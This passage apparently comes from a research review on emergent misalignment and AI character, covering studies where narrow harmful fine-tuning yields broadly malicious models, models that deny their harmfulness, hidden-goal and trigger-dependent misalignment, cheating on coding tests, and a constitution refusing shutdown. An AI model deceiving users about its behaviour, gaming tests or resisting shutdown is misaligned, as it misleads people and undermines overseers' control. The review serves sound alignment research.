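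This evidence is suggestive, but the method made villains likely to appear in the results. The researchers chose which features to test partly because the features' descriptions mentioned harm or manipulation. They also used a public collection of web pages as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data, and never tested whether removing such pages would prevent the effect. Many of the top pages were blogs and opinion pieces, and some were first-person accounts of abuse, so fiction is probably only one source.

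Stories about AI may also matter, because the model is writing lines for an AI character. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in discussions of AI takeover, and the researchers consider it extremely implausible that Claude's later training encouraged it.

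The test questions also contribute. One of the eight asks what the model would do as ruler of the world, so a villainous character doesn't have to raise the subject on its own.

Writers often give their villains ambitions, such as world domination, that few real offenders share. When a model goes from malice to wanting world domination, it therefore probably reflects a correlation that people believe in more than one found in how people behave.

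### Do people work the same way?

People probably judge others in a similar way. Someone who read thousands of answers with hidden security holes would suspect the author of sabotage, unless the author were teaching a security class. But they might conclude it was sabotage too early if they forget how rare malice is.

A programmer whose boss demands sloppy code for a year may become a worse programmer, but there is no obvious reason for her to start praising Nazis. She has her own life history and values, while a model has learned to continue text by a huge number of different people. If the persona selection model is right, training a model on insecure code teaches it what kind of author it is writing as, more than it gives an existing author bad habits.

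Some training data leads models to conclusions that few human readers would draw. *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* notes that models can become misaligned after training on nothing but unusual aesthetic preferences, such as a soft spot for out-of-tune recorder solos. Most people would find that eccentric, not sinister. The model may be picking up on a character who enjoys being contrary, or on the fact that a normal assistant wouldn't say such things. A correlation between bad taste and malice in people probably doesn't explain the misalignment.

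### Other explanations

Broad harmfulness may be easier to learn than narrow harmfulness. To give bad advice about medicine but nothing else, a model has to learn how to be harmful and also when not to be. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues, who argue that the broadly harmful solution fits the training data better and is more stable than the narrow one. Nadaf's results are broadly consistent with this. When he blocked the reckless pattern throughout training, misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour.

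This explanation is compatible with the persona selection model, since a malicious character could be the easy solution. But it doesn't by itself explain why asking for the insecure code makes such a difference in GPT-4o. The persona selection model does, because a programmer who is asked for insecure code has an innocent reason to write it.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning makes a model forget its safety training. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) offers this as a partial explanation and notes that harmless training data can also cause some misalignment, though much less. But models with no safety training to forget also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues found high rates of misalignment in a base model trained on insecure code, and Wang and colleagues found them in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.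 The base-model rates are uncertain because that model answered everything in code. One answer was a pop-up reading "join my cult", which could count as insecure code or as misalignment. Forgetting may still add to the effect, but it can't be the only cause.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training does a different kind of damage, making a model worse at telling characters apart. After such training, the models in this study gave less subtle, more black-and-white answers to questionnaires when playing different characters. This could be part of the reason a model seems malicious.

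Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the persona explanation most directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the models generalise from their training data in an ordinary way, and that the harm is greatest on prompts similar to that data. For 12 combinations of model and dataset, they used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 real user prompts were to the training data. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the trained model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73.

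They also compared models trained on insecure code with models that were only told to be evil. An evil character should be evil everywhere, and distance hardly mattered on average in the models told to be evil (−0.08, compared with −0.75 in the trained models).

The correlation varied widely between models, though. For instructed models, it was 0.69 in Gemma 3 but −0.66 in Olmo 3.1, where it was almost the same as after training. So a model with an evil persona can show the pattern that Li and colleagues treat as evidence against one. Their correlations are also inflated, because they averaged scores over up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the result from each model's best layer.

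Their other experiments are more convincing, and give strong evidence that different harmful datasets don't all activate one general direction for evil. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content roughly halved the rate of misaligned answers. In Olmo, the misalignment directions from medical and financial training were similar (cosine 0.77), but those from medical and insecure-code training were almost unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medically trained model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

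Even if misalignment depends partly on similarity to the training data, it still spreads to other topics. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 90% of the misaligned answers from a model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports had nothing to do with sport. A reader of the paper objected that the topics all involve open-ended advice, so the misalignment may not be very broad. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* also found that misalignment appears more readily when training and test prompts have a similar structure. Larger tests should help settle how broad the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark with 3,202 items on eight kinds of misaligned behaviour.

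The persona explanation could still be right if a model can learn that the assistant is malicious in some situations and not in others. But then we would need to know both the persona and which situations bring it out to predict the model's behaviour.

### Harmful models that call themselves harmless

If harmful training selected a single malicious character, that character should show up in what a model does and in how it describes itself. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko tested this in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) by training Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six harmful datasets. They asked each resulting model 350 questions ten times and scored its most harmful answer to each question. They also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more.

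| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the models trained on financial, sports and medical advice have a coherent persona, because their self-descriptions match their behaviour. They say that the other three, including the insecure-code model that was the original example of emergent misalignment, have an inverted persona.

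A second test gave the same result. The researchers showed each model one of its own answers, either harmless or harmful, beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% when it was harmful. The difference between the two groups of datasets also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, though less sharply.

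The inverted models did rate themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model did. On a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), they rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, while the original rated itself 0.04. In a preliminary analysis, the internal directions for harmful behaviour and for self-description were nearly at right angles in every model, which suggests that training can change one without much changing the other. This fits the earlier evidence that models' descriptions of themselves are poor predictors of their behaviour.

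These results count against a single malicious persona, but the insecure-code model's denials might be part of the character, since a saboteur who hides security holes in other people's code would also claim to be trustworthy. The harm in the security and legal datasets is hidden too, because they were filtered to remove openly harmful answers. By contrast, telling kayakers that they don't strictly need a life jacket does little to hide the harm.

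Weckauff and colleagues don't know which property of the data makes the difference. Wang and colleagues' subtly and obviously wrong answers would be a good test of whether it is concealment, because both sets cover the same topics. If it is, models trained on the subtle errors should call themselves aligned, and models trained on the obvious ones should admit that they are not.

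## What follows for shaping an assistant's character?

Links between traits can help developers, since training a model to refuse one kind of harmful request can make it refuse many other kinds. But the same links can also bring in traits nobody wanted, and developers can't yet predict well which ones. They should therefore use training data that shows the combination of traits they want, and afterwards measure the traits they didn't mean to change.

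### Choosing examples for the character they imply

Persona-based alignment means making an AI system safe by shaping the character it enacts. Marks and colleagues recommend that developers ask what sort of character would give a training answer, as well as whether the answer is good in itself.

Suppose a user asks an assistant what its confidential instructions are. The assistant could reply that it doesn't know, or that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that rewarding this lie would make the assistant more willing to lie in general. They also worry about training assistants to deny having moral status, because the model might infer that the character is hiding its beliefs and resents its developer. Both predictions come from the persona selection model, not from experiments.

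Marks and colleagues also suggest adding stories and other descriptions of AIs that behave admirably to the training text, as role models for the assistant. An assistant learns early in post-training that it is an AI, so it may draw on the AIs it has read about, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Developers can add the new examples during pretraining or in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training.

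Developers can also write down the character they want, as Anthropic has done in its constitution for Claude. Marks and colleagues describe the constitution as partly an attempt to create a new kind of AI character that post-training can then draw out. They also cite some evidence that a written description can change behaviour. In a 2023 experiment, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

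However, a written description of an assistant's character doesn't determine which of its values will change together in training. Liu and colleagues found that the wording of the values was almost no help in predicting this.

### Can one virtue bring others?

Developers can't write an example for every situation, so they need good behaviour to spread to situations their examples don't cover. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started with a version of Mistral-7B that they had trained only to be helpful. It gave harmful answers to 92.1% of 240 harmful requests.

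The researchers wrote four short constitutions. Three came from moral philosophy and required the assistant to follow duties, seek the best consequences or act virtuously, respectively. The fourth described a subordinate that serves humans and accepts their authority. Another model rewrote harmful answers to fit each constitution, and the researchers trained models on 500 of the rewritten answers plus 500 ordinary helpful ones. Some models were trained on many kinds of harmful request, and others only on harassment or only on illegal activity. The table gives the share of harmful answers after training.

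| Constitution | Many kinds of request | Harassment only | Illegal activity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue | 4.4% | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Duty | 6.3% | 22.8% | 10.2% |
| Consequences | 7.8% | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Subordinate | 15.8% | 35.8% | 19.4% |

Even the worst of the narrowly trained models gave far fewer harmful answers than the original. The models also improved on topics that the researchers had removed from the training data. Training on harassment alone cut the rate of harmful answers about chemical and biological dangers from 97.6% to between 32% and 44%.

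This is good evidence that refusals spread, but weaker evidence that virtue does. All 240 requests were harmful, so we can't tell from the scores whether the models developed a kinder character or a stronger habit of refusing. The ordinary helpful examples in the training data should at least have discouraged the models from refusing everything.

In a second test, Del Pinal and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 360 statements about ethics. The original model gave the utilitarian response to 61% of the statements about utilitarianism and the duty-based response to 63% of those about duty. These figures became 84% and 32% after training on consequence-based answers to harassment requests, and 35% and 96% after training on duty-based answers. Training on a single kind of request had therefore shifted the models' stated moral views in opposite directions.

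The researchers conclude that each constitution elicits a distinct ethical character, not just a generic good assistant. A simpler possibility is that the models learned arguments. The four constitutions lead to refusal for different reasons, and a model trained on one kind of reasoning may repeat it when asked about ethics. The test also relies on models' descriptions of themselves, which are often a poor guide to their behaviour.

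The subordinate models were the least safe under all three kinds of training. Perhaps a character whose main virtue is obedience has fewer reasons of its own to refuse. But the virtue constitution, which gave the lowest rate after broad training, tells the assistant to evaluate instructions rather than treat them as commands, and to refuse to will its own shutdown as an act of humiliation. A developer who wants an assistant that people can easily switch off might not want all of that character.

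### Do good role models help?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested the advice about role models by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text and another from web text with most discussion of AI removed. For two more, the researchers added millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the training text, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

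They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as designing a successor loyal to its developers' goals or one loyal to the AI's own. They had written the artificial documents to match the scenarios drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Training text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
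|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so the 45% and 51% are weak evidence that stories of rebellious AIs make models rebellious. The improvement after removing AI discussion does suggest that some of this text is harmful. The evidence that good examples help is much stronger, especially because it extends to the textbook scenarios.

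Part of the benefit remained after post-training. When the post-trained models were told to be helpful, harmless and honest, the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training gave most of the benefit. The documents also lowered average scores on general ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

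The type of role model mattered. Tice and colleagues also tried fiction, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful, steadfast AI companion, but it worked much less well than the artificial documents. Much of a story is plot and scenery, and a kind fictional companion gives little guidance about designing a successor. The artificial documents also resembled the test much more closely. Stories about kind AIs may therefore not be enough to give a small model good judgement in dangerous situations.

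The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment when the researchers later trained the models on narrowly harmful data. A good starting character makes bad behaviour less likely by default, but further training can still change that character.

### When the wanted combination is rare

One reason not to rely on trait clusters is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one way seems to give it a villain's other traits too. A less dramatic reason is that developers may want traits that seldom go together in people or in fiction.

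An assistant should be diligent, but not so obedient that it carries out a cruel order. In the French version of Milgram's experiment, more conscientious participants were willing to give stronger shocks. An assistant should also be cautious without being anxious. However, steering Qwen towards nervousness made it comply with fewer harmful requests, so some of Qwen's caution may be tied to anxiety.

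An exaggerated correlation can make some combinations of traits much rarer in a model's characters than in people. If diligence and obedience follow the bell curve and correlate at 0.3 in people (a figure made up for this example), about one person in 330 is in the top tenth for diligence and the bottom tenth for obedience. If a model has learned a correlation of 0.7, only about one in 24,000 of its characters fits that description.

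Training examples that show the rare combination could probably overcome those odds, since each example can count heavily against the other characters. The greater danger is that the examples never test obedience at all. If training selects characters from the top tenth for diligence and reveals nothing else about them, their average obedience, in standard deviations above the mean, will be

average obedience = r × 1.75

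That is about 0.5 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.2 at a correlation of 0.7. The developer would get an unusually obedient assistant without asking for one.

Some traits that developers want in an assistant hardly exist in people. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off or modified, comfort with having no lasting memory, and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself. They recommend adding characters with these traits to the training text, because it contains few already. They don't report testing this specifically for shutdown. The results from Tice and colleagues offer some support, because their scenarios include AIs tempted to avoid being shut down, but the overall scores don't show how much the models improved on those scenarios.

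### Asking for the bad behaviour

When developers can't avoid training on flawed examples, inoculation prompting can limit the damage. They ask for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompt, then leave that request out when people use the model. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

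In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters, and it learned both of these harmless traits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example, the trained model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. A model can therefore learn one trait without the other even if the two occur together in every example.

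Tan and colleagues then trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and unpopular tastes in art and music. Telling each model during training that it was "a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misaligned answers for all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. For insecure code, a similar instruction that didn't mention the flaws had no such effect.

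In another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) checked whether models still learn useful skills. In one test, they trained a small Qwen model on cheating programs, which worked only for the test case shown in the prompt. When the training prompts included a request for such programs, the model later wrote correct programs more often and cheated less than a model trained without the request. The method also reduced flattery, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

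Wichers and colleagues found several weaknesses:

- Developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent.
- Small changes of wording matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".
- The protection may fade with longer training.
- Two of the six models became more likely to misbehave when asked to.

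Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. But such instructions can be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to draw out the unwanted trait, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

### Does inoculation remove the bad character or hide it?

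Marks and colleagues argue that inoculation works because writing insecure code on request is not evidence of malice. Tan and colleagues propose instead that the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure during training to change the model as a whole. Their explanation fits the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction better, because calling an assistant evil doesn't excuse its behaviour. The model may simply learn to be malicious when the prompt resembles the ones used in training.

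The experiments in *Conditional misalignment* support this worry. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction later gave misaligned answers when told to be truth-seeking or honest. These harmless instructions did not have that effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

Training GPT-4.1 on another dataset of innocuous biographical details, such as a love of Wagner, led it to identify as Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the format of the training data. The researchers inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. This almost eliminated the problem in nine of ten training runs, but repeating the instruction made the model identify as Hitler nearly every time. Even telling it never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had this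 effect. The Hitler persona reappeared much less often with a differently worded inoculation.

The same paper qualifies a control from the original work on emergent misalignment, in which the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data seemed harmless on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question was framed as material for a class. GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

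Training a model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt helps somewhat. In one test with GPT-4.1, this reduced misaligned answers under the exact training instruction from 21.6% to 11.6% and eliminated them under two similar instructions. This matters in practice because, according to the paper, Anthropic has used inoculation in training its own models, probably on answers those models wrote.

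Newer versions are designed to limit the leaks. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that giving some training examples a neutral prompt preserved more of the wanted trait and leaked less of the unwanted one, on average across six set-ups. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a learned label that users can't type. This method leaked less than other inoculation methods when the unwanted behaviour was cheating on code, but failed on flattery and toxic replies. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* moves inoculation to an earlier stage of training, but the resulting model was still sensitive to related cues, such as being told it was in "quarantine mode".

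### Should developers reason from behaviour or belief?

Marks and colleagues compare reasoning about training to how parents and teachers reason about children. They also recommend drawing on knowledge of the text a model learned from. The two approaches can give different answers, because people's behaviour differs from how writers portray it.

Popular beliefs about which traits go together are a better starting point for guessing what a model will do than measurements of real people. Trait directions in Qwen closely match people's impressions of fictional characters, and several models portray outgoing characters as careless, although outgoing people are slightly more conscientious than average. A developer who relied on the human measurements would expect a more sociable assistant to be slightly more careful, but it might be less careful. For an assistant, popular beliefs about AI matter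 too.

Neither source is reliable enough to replace a test. In the study by Hunter and colleagues, results from the same training on other models predicted side effects far better than human psychology did. A trial run on a cheaper model is therefore likely to be more useful than either kind of theory.

Measurements of human behaviour are still useful for deciding what to aim for. They show that many careless people are harmless and many diligent people refuse bad orders, so combinations of traits that look odd in fiction can be coherent. Developers could base the characters they write into training data on such people.

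### What if there is more to a model than its character?

All of this assumes that the character largely determines what the assistant does. Critics sometimes picture a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. On this view, the model has its own goals and only plays the assistant, so improving the character would leave those goals unchanged.

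Marks and colleagues also describe a less extreme possibility, in which training creates a simple mechanism for switching between characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developer trains it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up, so that the system deceives its users even though neither character lies.

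They give two reasons to think characters explain most of what today's assistants do. Post-training may mainly draw out abilities a model already has, and reusing a character learned in pretraining fits the training data more easily than building a new kind of agent. They add that, outside the usual chat format, trained assistants mostly continue text as base models do.

They also report an exception. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model prefers and one it dislikes, and had it continue the user's text. It chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1%. The base model showed no such preference on average across similar tests. The assistant's preferences had affected text that was meant to be the user's. This could mean that the model itself has goals, or just that the assistant's traits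 carry over into other text.

The reply from Marks and colleagues is plausible for assistants trained mostly on conversation, because a helpful character fits that training well. It is less reassuring for systems trained heavily on tasks that no human character performs. The example of Alice and Bob also shows why developers need to test the whole system's behaviour, not just whether its character seems honest.

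### Checks after training

The most useful check is to measure traits that the training was not meant to change. Tice and colleagues did this with about 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and the Dark Triad. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs hardly changed the Big Five scores but lowered the Machiavellianism and psychopathy scores, compared with ordinary web text. Developers should compare such changes with those from a similar amount of neutral training, which can also shift traits.

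Some test prompts should resemble the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. After training on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary conversation, the rate of misaligned answers was below 0.4% on standard questions but 25% when the instructions asked for answers formatted like code.

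Developers can also avoid teaching false correlations. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on restaurant reviews in which every mention of ambience came with a high rating. The model learned to rely on ambience. It did worse on reviews with the opposite pattern than a model trained on data without the correlation. Similarly, if every diligent answer in a dataset is also obedient, nothing in the data distinguishes the two traits. Some examples should show an assistant working carefully on a reasonable request, and others should show it examining a harmful order just as carefully and refusing.

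Unusual combinations of traits also carry a risk. Del Pinal and colleagues warn that mixing the best answers from several moral theories could produce an "ethical Frankenstein", a model whose behavior in new situations depends on which of several half-formed characters wins out. They haven't tested this, but one could do so directly by training one model on diligent, obedient answers and another on equally diligent answers that include justified refusals, then giving both an unfamiliar order to harm someone.
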